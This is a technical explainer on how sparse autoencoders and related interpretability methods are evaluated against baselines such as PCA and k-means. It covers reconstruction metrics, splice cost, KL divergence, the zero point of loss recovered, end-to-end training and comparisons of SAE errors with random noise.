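Stochastic parameter decomposition uses only rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, so no single piece can equal a typical network, but a trivial solution is still possible. A small trained function predicts how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 to 1, and training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between that importance and 1. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) notes that if training only minimized output error, the function could do perfectly by giving every subcomponent an importance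 of 1. Nothing would ever be removed, much as an identity map keeps every axis. The method therefore also penalizes the importance values.

The 2026 successor to this method adds a penalty term because, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) observes, several unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a rank-one matrix. If the network uses them on different inputs, the importance penalty is the same whether or not they are merged into one subcomponent. The new term penalizes a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens in proportion to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This quantity is about 9,970 for one subcomponent used on 1,000 tokens, but about 8,970 in total for two used on 500 tokens each, so the term favors splitting them.

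This method also adds a leftover component to each weight matrix, equal to whatever the subcomponents miss. The sum is then exact by construction, so it is useless as evidence. A better test is to switch off everything the method marks as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues did this with a four-layer language model whose prediction loss is 2.71. With the leftovers removed but all subcomponents on, the loss was 2.72. It rose to 2.94 when they kept only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, about 205 per token out of some 10,000 in use. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training. The 2.72 result mainly shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights, while the 2.94 result measures how well a sparse selection of them works.

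### What each baseline tests

The lowest baseline is the mean, which uses no active latents and scores 0. An SAE with a negative score does worse than this constant.

A baseline built from the model's own neurons tests whether learning new directions was worthwhile. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of each activation and sets the others to zero. An SAE with $k$ active latents should reconstruct better than this, and its latents should also be easier to understand. Automated interpretability tests provide evidence for the latter. In these tests, a language model writes a description of a unit, and the score depends on how well the description predicts where the unit fires. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier work in which SAE latents score much better than neurons, even when only the most active neurons in a layer are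 counted.

PCA is a baseline for testing whether sparsity helps. It finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance lies along them. The fixed version of the baseline keeps the first $k$ directions for every token, which gives the lowest squared error possible with $k$ fixed directions. If an SAE with an L0 of $k$ doesn't reconstruct better than this, using different latents for different tokens hasn't improved its reconstruction over the fixed baseline. An adaptive version keeps the $k$ largest PCA coefficients of each token, so it can also use different directions for different tokens, but only from a perpendicular set.

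Delisle and Tan ran both versions on nine models. They gave PCA and the SAEs 64 coefficients each and measured the share of content variance (the variance outside PC1) that each method missed. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
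| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |

The SAEs beat adaptive PCA in all nine models, usually by a wide margin. This is evidence that sparse sums of learned directions describe activations better than perpendicular axes do. The comparison isn't quite even, because the SAEs choose from four times as many directions. The SAEs also missed 12 to 32% of the content variance in this test. Beating PCA doesn't show that the learned directions are the model's features, since a dictionary may fit well for other reasons, discussed in the comparison with random dictionaries.

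K-means clustering tests whether adding parts together helps. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the activations, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. The reconstruction of an activation is its assigned centre. In SAE terms, each token has one active latent with a strength of 1, so L0 is 1 and no reconstruction is a sum of several properties.

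StefanHex compared SAEs with k-means clustering after wondering whether the high variance explained by SAEs was evidence for superposition. An SAE that compresses 512 numbers into about 100 active latents might only be sorting the data into groups, even though the compression suggests it has found some structure. Before the formula was corrected, the best k-means score was 90%, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched. The corrected k-means scores range from 72 to 87%, similar to the original SAE design but below the better ones.

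StefanHex considers the corrected result evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and notes that the clustering and SAE scores form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot. The result came from a weekend experiment, and the comparison wasn't entirely fair to SAEs, which researchers usually train for a much higher L0. Still, if a method that never adds two directions together can explain 80% of the variance, an SAE's score of 80% is not evidence that activations are sums of sparse features.

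K-means scores need the same correction for massive activations as SAE scores. GPT-2's massive activations are mainly at first positions, so two clusters, one for first positions and one for everything else, should explain most of the total variance without distinguishing one text from another. The score also depends on the number of clusters, since with one cluster per activation the error is zero and L0 is still 1.

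### Dense latents inside a sparse average

An SAE can contain a piece of the identity map and still have a low L0. If $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, then

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i$$

Ten latents that fire on every token add as much to L0 as 10,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. An SAE with an L0 of 64 might therefore have 40 latents that are always on and only 24 others active on a typical token. The 40 would work like fixed PCA, which explains nearly half the content variance in GPT-2 with 64 components. A few frequent latents are enough to have this effect. If 80 of an SAE's 131,000 latents (0.06%) each fired on 30% of tokens, they would account for 24 of its L0.

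Researchers call latents like these dense. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use the term for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, then scored each latent by its highest product with any other. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and these were opposed pairs rather than duplicates. Like $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ in the identity dictionary, such a pair covers both halves of a line, which a single latent can't do because its strength can't be negative.

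Sun and colleagues argue that many dense latents track real signals and are not just junk that lowers the error. They took the dense latents of an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, removed the directions these latents span from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training longer didn't reduce their number. The density therefore seems to come from the activations and not from a fault in training.

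Some of the signals are things a model would plausibly need on every token:

- how far the token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text;
- whether the token is a content word, such as a noun or verb, or a function word;
- which letter the next token is likely to begin with;
- how uncertain the prediction should be.

For the last of these, they removed individual latents' directions from the activations and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed. Removing some latents had a far larger effect than removing randomly chosen ones. The effect shrank when they froze the model's final rescaling of the activation, which suggests that the model controls its confidence through that step.

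The case is incomplete, because the researchers explain less than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also warn that dense latents may span the right space without pointing along the right directions in it. Latents that are nearly always active together can be rotated among themselves with little effect on the reconstruction, like the axes of the identity map. A dense latent may therefore help represent a real signal even though its direction is arbitrary, and variance explained can't show whether this is so.

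### Skip connections in transcoders

Some transcoders have a dense part that L0 leaves out altogether. Paulo and colleagues proposed the skip transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The first term is an ordinary transcoder with $k$ active latents. The second multiplies the whole input by a matrix, so every input number can affect every output number on every token. In Gemma-2-2B this matrix has 5.3 million entries, but L0 is $k$ with or without it.

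The skip connection helps. In Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents of which 32 are active, replacing the MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction raised the model's loss by 1.23% without the skip and 0.73% with it. With 64 active latents, the figures were 1.46% and 0.59%. The latents were no harder to interpret, and their interpretability scores rose slightly in most of the tests. Paulo and colleagues argue that because the skip handles the nearly linear part of the MLP, the latents can represent more useful things.

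This design is reasonable, and a fixed matrix is easier to analyse than a nonlinear MLP. But Paulo and colleagues left interpreting the skip connection to later work, so the readable latents account for only part of the low error. Suppose an affine map alone (a matrix and an offset) explains 80% of the output variance, and the full skip transcoder explains 90%. The latents then explain half of the variance that the affine map misses, which is a much weaker result than explaining 90% of the total. The natural baseline is therefore the same model with $k = 0$, trained separately, and only the improvement over it should be attributed to the latents.

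### Charging for error and active latents together

Variance explained and L0 each have a trivial winner. Description length combines them by asking how many bits it would take to send the activations to someone who already has the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a simple upper bound for the cost per token:

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

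Each active latent takes $B$ bits for its strength and $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it among the $D$ latents. For a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this comes to $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or about 1,405 bits. The identity map sends all 768 numbers in a fixed order, so it needs no bits to identify them, but at 7 bits each they still take 5,376 bits.

The comparison is biased toward the SAE because it ignores reconstruction error. The SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the identity map reconstructs its input exactly. One solution is to compare only decompositions with the same error. Another is to also count the bits needed to correct each reconstruction.

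If 7% of the variance is left and the errors are spread evenly across directions, each error is about a quarter the size of the original number ($\sqrt{0.07} \approx 0.26$), so sending it to the same precision takes about 1.9 fewer bits. The corrections then take about $768 \times 5.1$, or 3,900 bits, which brings the SAE's total to roughly 5,310. That is still less than the identity map's total, but only by about 1%.

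On the same rough assumptions, an SAE with equally many active latents that explained 99% of the variance would need about 4,230 bits in total, a fifth fewer than the identity map. One that explained 90% would need about 5,500, more than the identity map. So a variance score that sounds high may barely justify the latents needed to reach it.

Description length also penalises the opposite extreme that Gao and colleagues described, a dictionary with a latent for every possible activation and an L0 of 1. For GPT-2 and texts of 128 tokens, this dictionary needs $50{,}257^{128}$ latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The correct sum is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE's 1,405. Sending this impossibly large dictionary would take additional bits, which the formula leaves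 out because a normal dictionary is small compared with the data.

In less extreme cases, description length can still rank dictionaries differently from L0. Suppose two independent properties, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.2. A dictionary with three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", reconstructs equally well and has an L0 of 0.19, so it looks better on a plot of L0 against error. But specifying which latents are active takes about 0.95 bits per token with three latents and 0.94 with two, so the simpler dictionary has the shorter description length. If A and B usually occurred together, adding a separate latent for "both" would shorten the description.

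Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the approach on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error (MSE), so MSE gave no basis for choosing among them. The densest SAEs learned small fragments of digits, and the sparsest learned latents that looked like whole digits from the data. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share.

Digits are a much easier case than language. Bricken and colleagues found that in language, a short description is not always readable. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person be able to understand each latent separately and combine the explanations by simple addition, which a count of bits does not test.

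## Running the model on the reconstruction: loss, KL divergence and loss recovered

An SAE that reconstructs activations better than principal components and clusters may still leave out something the model needs. Splicing tests for this directly by replacing an activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. A large change is clear evidence that the reconstruction lost something important. A small change is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the usual way of reporting the change can make serious damage appear as a difference of only a few percentage points. Researchers can also train an SAE to preserve the predictions even though its reconstructions look little like the original activations.

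### How splicing works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a place in the model. This is usually the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to, but it can also be the output of a single MLP or attention block.
2. Run the model normally on test text and save the probabilities it gives to every possible next token.
3. Run it again on the same text. At the chosen place, pass each token's activation through the SAE and put the reconstruction in its place.
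4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, with unchanged weights.
5. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

Most researchers replace the activation at every token. Each prediction then depends on many reconstructions, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. Replacing the activation at a single token isolates the damage from that one reconstruction, including any damage to later predictions. This takes a separate run for each token, so it suits a close study of a few texts better than routine scoring.

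The result also depends on where the reconstruction is spliced in. Later layers receive only the reconstruction if it replaces the residual stream, but if it replaces one MLP's output, the rest of the residual stream still reaches them intact. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same at all the places they tested, but splicing into the residual stream consistently raised the loss more.

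They left special tokens, such as start markers, out of their averages. Whether to replace the activations at those tokens is a separate choice. If the SAE replaces the start marker's activation with a bad reconstruction, every later prediction can get worse, even when the average excludes the marker.

### Splice cost and KL divergence

A model's prediction loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of $-\ln p$ over the test tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. The splice cost is the rise in this loss:

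$$\text{splice cost} = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

The loss is logarithmic, so if splicing in the reconstruction raises it by 0.1 nats, the correct token's probability typically falls to $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its original value. If the loss rises by 1 nat, the probability typically falls to about 37% of its original value.

The splice cost depends only on the correct token. KL divergence compares the whole list of probabilities. If $p_t(v)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the spliced model's,

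$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Suppose a text reads "She ordered a bowl of" and the model considers four continuations:

| Next word | Original model | Spliced model |
|---|---|---|
| soup | 50% | 50% |
| rice | 30% | 5% |
| pasta | 15% | 15% |
| gravel | 5% | 30% |

If the next word is "soup", the loss is 0.69 in both runs, so the splice adds no loss. But the spliced model now gives "gravel" six times the probability of "rice". The KL divergence reflects this change and is 0.45 nats.

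Over a large amount of text, the average increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction tends to agree with the KL divergence. In this example, the loss would have risen by $\ln 6$, or 1.79, if the next word had been "rice", and fallen by the same amount if it had been "gravel". Weighting these changes by the original probabilities and adding them gives $0.30 \times 1.79 - 0.05 \times 1.79 = 0.45$, which is the KL divergence. So if the model's original probabilities match how often each word occurs, the average increase in loss approaches the KL divergence as the test set grows.

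Neuronpedia's page for a public Gemma-2-2B SAE, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists a splice cost of 0.11 and a KL divergence of 0.10. The two values are close here, but they are more likely to differ on small test sets or on text unlike the training data. KL divergence is also steadier because it is never negative at any token, while positive and negative values of the splice cost can cancel out across tokens.

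Both measures are averages, so they can hide severe damage to an ability the model rarely uses. If a splice ruins the model's arithmetic and adds 3 nats of loss on the 0.1% of tokens that need arithmetic, average loss rises by only 0.003 nats. Neither measure depends on whether anyone can understand the latents.

Gao and colleagues tried a variant that tests understanding. For each latent of a GPT-2 SAE, they automatically produced a simple explanation made of short token patterns that should activate it. They then predicted the latent's strengths from the explanation alone, decoded the predictions, and ran GPT-2 on the resulting reconstruction. GPT-2 retained more of its performance than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens would account for, and larger and sparser SAEs did better. A latent that reduces the reconstruction error but has no simple explanation adds little to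 the score on this test.

### Why squared error and splice cost come apart

Squared error counts a mistake equally in every direction, but the later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error $e$, a standard approximation is

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \text{squared error} = e^\top e$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the output responds to a change in each direction. Suppose there are two directions, with sensitivities of 1 and 0.002. An error of $(1, 0)$ has a squared length of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.5. An error of $(0, 3)$ has a squared length of 9 but a KL divergence of only 0.009. The SAE with nine times the squared error does less than a fiftieth of the damage.

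Real models have directions like the second one. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied the first principal component (PC1) late in GPT-2. At every position after the first, they replaced the activation's component along PC1 with the value from a different text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 leading components. An ordinary SAE still reconstructed this direction accurately, because the direction has high variance.

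Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that their GPT-2 SAEs reconstructed the first token's activation unusually well by normalised error. But in the layers where that activation is very large, replacing activations with their reconstructions damaged the prediction at the first position more than predictions elsewhere. They suggest that attention at later tokens uses the large values, which matter little for predicting the next token.

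A small example shows how both findings can be true. Let the first token's activation be $(100, 3)$, where the 100 is the massive value and the 3 is information about the next token. The reconstruction $(100, 0)$ has a squared error of only 0.09% of the activation's squared length. For an ordinary token with activation $(4, 3)$ and reconstruction $(4, 2)$, the figure is 4%. But if the last layer subtracts the massive value before making a prediction, as Gao and colleagues think may happen, the first reconstruction has lost all the information about the next token, while the second keeps two thirds of it.

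The two measures can also rank layers differently. In GPT-2, normalised error rose from layer to layer and then fell in the last two, but splicing in the reconstruction increased the loss more in later layers, including those two.

Differences between models are even harder to predict. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the SAEs for Pythia-70M missed the least content but did the second-most damage when spliced in, 0.176 nats. The SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B missed more than twice as much content but did only 0.089 nats of damage. So even after correcting for PC1, reconstruction error is a poor predictor of how much damage splicing will do in a different model.

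Squared error is more useful within one family of SAEs. When Gao and colleagues varied only the number of latents and kept L0 fixed, both the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction and the KL divergence followed a smooth power law in the MSE. But the relation changed with the training method. For example, at the same MSE and L0, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions. The relation also failed to hold when Gao and colleagues activated more latents at test time than in training, which made the MSE much worse but had a milder effect on the loss.

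### Loss recovered and its zero point

A splice cost of 0.11 nats means little to most readers, so many papers convert it to a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with something uninformative, usually a vector of zeros. The score is 100% for the untouched model and 0% for the model with its activation replaced this way.

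If the original loss is 2, the spliced loss is 3 and the loss with zeros is 13, the score is $10/11$, or 91%, even though the correct token's typical probability has dropped from 13.5% to 5.0%. The score is high because the comparison is with a model badly damaged by the zeros. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8, so the model that defines a score of zero in this example does worse than random guessing.

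The Gemma-2-2B SAE on Neuronpedia is a real example of this effect. The loss is 2.94 originally, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with the activation removed, so the score is 0.99. The loss of 12.44, which would score zero, is almost exactly the 12.45 that uniform guessing would give over Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. With a baseline this high, each percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to 0.095 nats, so an SAE that raised the loss by almost half a nat would still score 95%.

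Another possible baseline is mean ablation, which replaces every activation with the average activation. The average is closer than a zero vector to what later layers normally receive, so mean ablation often raises the loss less than zero ablation does, and the same reconstruction then gets a lower score. Mean ablation also matches the baseline for variance explained, where always predicting the average scores 0.

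There is a limit to how low the zero point can go if the replacement is the same vector at every token of the residual stream. The later layers then have no information about the text, so they make the same prediction everywhere. The best possible constant prediction gives each token its overall frequency in the language, which is known as a unigram model. With original and spliced losses of 2 and 3, and made-up but plausible losses for the other two cases, the score varies as follows:

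| Zero point | Its loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | 13 | 91% |
| Activation set to its average | 8 | 83% |
| Unigram model | 7 | 80% |

The damage is the same in all three rows. If replacing the activations with zeros counts as 0%, the unigram model would score 55%, even though it ignores the text.

For SAEs at one place in a model, loss recovered gives the same ranking as the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction, because it only rescales that increase. Comparisons of loss recovered across places are unreliable. Suppose that removing a single MLP's output raises the loss by 0.5 nats, while removing the residual stream raises it by 10 nats. A reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.1 nats would then score 80% at the MLP and 99% in the residual stream.

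Gao and colleagues objected to the zero-ablation score in 2024 for this reason, but it remains in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests a more compact SAE design on Pythia-70M, reports loss recovered relative to zero ablation as one of its three main measures. A reader can convert this score back to a loss only if the paper also gives the original model's loss and the loss under zero ablation.

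### Translating splice cost into training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed estimating the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the spliced one. Researchers first need a curve of loss against training compute for a family of similar models. They find the compute at which the curve reaches the spliced model's loss, then divide it by the compute used to train the original model.

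"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that splicing a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 gave the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the SAE's loss recovered was 98.2%. A score that looks nearly perfect can therefore accompany an increase in loss as large as the one from cutting training compute tenfold.

The figures differ so much because loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows. Suppose a model family's loss follows $1.7 + a\,C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is training compute and $a$ is a constant. The share of compute that survives a splice cost of $\Delta$ is then

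$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{original}} - 1.7}{L_{\text{original}} + \Delta - 1.7}\right)^{1/0.15}$$

The same increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction is more serious for a better model. If the original model has a loss of 3.0, an increase of 0.1 makes it equivalent to a model trained with 61% of the compute. If the original loss is 2.0, the same increase makes it equivalent to a model trained with only 15%.

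A newer comparison uses a smaller model instead of a fitted curve. In Delisle and Tan's 2026 measurements, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.967, and splicing in a standard SAE raises it to 3.205. Pythia-1.4B, with no SAE, has a loss of 3.190 on the same text. The SAE therefore makes the larger model slightly worse than one with a fifth as many parameters. Pythia's developers trained both models on the same amount of text, so training the smaller one took roughly a fifth of the compute. With the bypass method described earlier, the larger model's loss is 3.180, slightly lower than the smaller model's.

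This is not a limit on what SAEs can do. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on 5 million tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for their GPT-4 SAE. For their 2025 SAEs, McDougall and colleagues report only the raw increase in loss. Converting that to a compute equivalent would require a loss curve for models comparable to Gemma 3.

Compute equivalents depend on good scaling curves, which take a lot of compute to produce. They can also mislead, because a spliced large model may have lost different abilities from those missing in a small model with the same loss. How much the loss matters depends on what the SAE is for. It may not matter to someone who uses one latent to detect a topic, but it should matter to someone who offers the dictionary as an account of what the model computes, because that account leaves out whatever separates GPT-4 from a model trained with a tenth of its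 compute.

### Training an SAE on the model's output

If splice cost matters more than squared error, it seems natural to train on it. Braun and colleagues did this in 2024 with end-to-end SAEs. At each training step they spliced the SAE's reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers, and adjusted the SAE to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The model's own weights stayed fixed. The loss has no term for the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

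By the usual plots, end-to-end SAEs work very well. At the same L0, splicing in an end-to-end SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss by less than 45% as much as splicing in an ordinary SAE's. In a middle layer, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token to keep the increase to about 0.14 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed 27.5.

The reconstructions, however, were poor. After the first position, they had on average 31% of the original activation's length, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. At the first position, they had 11%. The model can still perform well partly because its layers rescale each vector to a standard length before processing it. The reconstructions' directions were also less accurate, and activations in all the later layers were further from the originals, even after Braun and colleagues corrected for length.

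Different internal activity can produce similar predictions. Suppose one later neuron takes the first number of an activation as input, another takes the second, and both have the same effect on the output. If the original activation is $(4, 0)$, a reconstruction of $(0, 4)$ produces the same prediction through the wrong neuron, so the KL divergence is zero even though the squared error is 32. Transcoders can also match outputs through the wrong steps, and detecting this requires testing the mechanism itself.

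Two end-to-end SAEs trained on KL alone with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, while ordinary SAEs with different seeds learned similar ones. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that many sets of latents can produce the same outputs.

They therefore tested a variant that also has to match the later layers. If the SAE sits at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, the loss becomes

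$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}_k - a_k \rVert^2$$

where $a_k$ is the original activation at layer $k$, $\hat{a}_k$ is the activation there after splicing, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The reconstruction $(0, 4)$ would now incur a penalty, because the difference remains in the residual stream after the two neurons have acted. The sum starts one layer after the splice, so the SAE can still leave out anything that later layers never use.

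With about 37 active latents, splicing in this variant's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.125 nats. Its errors in later layers were almost the same as an ordinary SAE's, and its latents were again similar from seed to seed. Its automated interpretability scores were at least as good. It also left out the PC1 direction, which mattered little after the first position. The ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from that direction, and the variant had 2 in the same region. The main drawback is that training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

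Braun and colleagues discuss the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. They answer that an explanation should account for more of a model's performance, so optimising for this is legitimate. This is a fair defence of the goal, but low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the individual latents matter more in the model's computation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested that directly in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They chose latents that were not active in a text, pushed GPT-2's activations along those latents' directions, and measured how much the predictions changed. At similar L0, the latents of the purely end-to-end SAE had the smallest effect of the three designs. Lee and Heimersheim had expected end-to-end training to find the most influential directions, and they suspect that it instead spreads latents too evenly over all directions. They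 also caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more performance with the same number of latents.

They also varied the length of the error, which is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two typical activations in that layer are about 82 apart. End-to-end training had apparently put large errors in directions that had little effect on the model's output. An ordinary SAE's errors raised the KL divergence about as much as realistic random changes of the same length. This comparison requires carefully chosen random changes.

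### Fine-tuning with KL at the end of training

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper approach, which is to train on squared error as usual and bring in the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss for this final stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

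Recomputing $\alpha$ for every batch gives the two terms equal weight. Otherwise, one could dominate the other, since their ratio ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer. Keeping the squared error in the loss discourages the SAE from producing a completely different activation that still leads to the right output.

The fine-tuning removed 20 to 50% of the increase in loss caused by splicing in the reconstruction. In Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents per token, but did worse at 20. McDougall and colleagues later used the same approach on some of their SAEs for Gemma 3.

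Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to existing weight matrices, brought similar gains, as did a small extra transformation after the SAE. Combining these repairs with fine-tuning added very little, so they probably all fix the same error. A rank-2 correction applied to the SAE alone achieved more than half of the full benefit.

If such a small correction removes a good part of the splice cost, an SAE with a lower splice cost may have essentially the same latents as another SAE, plus a correction that the other lacks. On SAEBench, the lower splice cost of fine-tuned ReLU SAEs did not come with better latents for every purpose. These SAEs were better at representing known concepts with single latents and at changing one fact about an entity without disturbing others, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

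### Splicing several layers at once

Published tests of how much a reconstruction degrades the model nearly always replace one layer at a time. Tracing a computation through a model requires latents at several layers, and replacing those layers together degrades the model much more than you would expect from the single-layer scores.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, using public SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. The paper also trained LoRA corrections to the language model on 15 million tokens, to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's.

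| SAEs spliced in | Layers | Loss | Loss after adapting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | every 6th, from 6 to 30 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | every 4th, from 4 to 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | every 3rd, from 3 to 30 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | every 2nd, from 2 to 30 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With five SAEs, the model is already worse than a unigram model. With fifteen, its loss is close to the 11.8 that uniform guessing would give over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The loss is lower with seven SAEs than with five, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number.

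One reason for the rapid growth is that each SAE was trained on clean activations. When several SAEs are spliced in together, only the first receives clean activations. The second receives activations distorted by the first, so it makes larger errors, which carry over to the third. Adding up the effects of individual splices therefore doesn't predict the total effect.

Adapting the model greatly reduces the damage, but the SAEs then explain a modified Llama. The low losses in the last column were measured on that modified model, and a circuit found in it may not exist in the original. Karvonen gives this as a reason to fine-tune the SAE instead.

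Researchers who trace circuits often avoid the problem by adding each SAE's error back in at every layer. The model then behaves exactly as before, so splicing in the SAEs adds no loss by construction. Leftover components in weight decompositions have the same effect. Chen and colleagues point out that adding the errors back makes the circuit less interpretable, because part of the computation now runs through error vectors that no latent describes.

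## Is the damage worse than noise of the same size?

Almost any change to an activation does some damage, so the damage from splicing in an SAE's reconstruction does not by itself show whether the SAE's errors are unusually harmful. Researchers can check by moving the activation the same distance in a random direction and comparing the damage. In the first published comparison, in March 2024, SAE errors looked several times worse than random changes. By October, a more realistic choice of noise had removed most of the gap.

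### How the test works

Take a token with activation $x$ and reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The length of the error is $\epsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$. Draw a random direction $u$ of length one and form

$$x_{\text{noise}} = x + \epsilon\,u$$

We then splice in $\hat{x}$ on one run and $x_{\text{noise}}$ on another, measure the KL divergence from the original model each time, and divide the first divergence by the second. Both vectors are the same distance from $x$, so their squared errors are equal and any difference in KL divergence must come from the direction of the error. The noise is called isotropic if every direction is equally likely.

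"The same size" can mean two things when the splice covers many tokens. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) distinguishes matching the error's total length across all positions from matching its length at each position. If two tokens have errors of length 3 and 4, the total length is 5. Noise of length 5 on the first token and none on the second has the same total length but is a very different disturbance. Matching the length at each token avoids this problem.

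### The first result

Wes Gurnee ran the test on GPT-2 small, using public SAEs and 2 million tokens of text. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as isotropic noise of equal length, depending on the layer. The gap in prediction loss was similar. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, which is to be expected because the rest of the residual stream stays intact.

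Gurnee ruled out shrinkage as an explanation for the damage. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening each original to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, produced almost no KL divergence. Stretching the reconstructions back to full length made the damage slightly worse. So the damage came from the reconstructions' direction.

The other explanation was that SAE errors at different tokens might resemble each other and add up, while independent noise would partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only the 32nd token in 16,000 texts. All the KL divergences were lower, but at that token the divergence from the SAE was still more than twice the divergence from the noise, and the gap persisted over the following tokens.

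The gap between the damage from reconstruction and the damage from noise varied a lot across tokens. For individual tokens in a middle layer, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random draws of noise of the same size. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as typical noise, while others did far more. Tokens with a large gap in one layer tended to have one in other layers too, but they had no obvious property in common, and rare tokens were no worse than frequent ones.

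### Why isotropic noise is too gentle

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and so does the model's sensitivity. Much of an isotropic noise vector's length lies in directions that later layers barely use.

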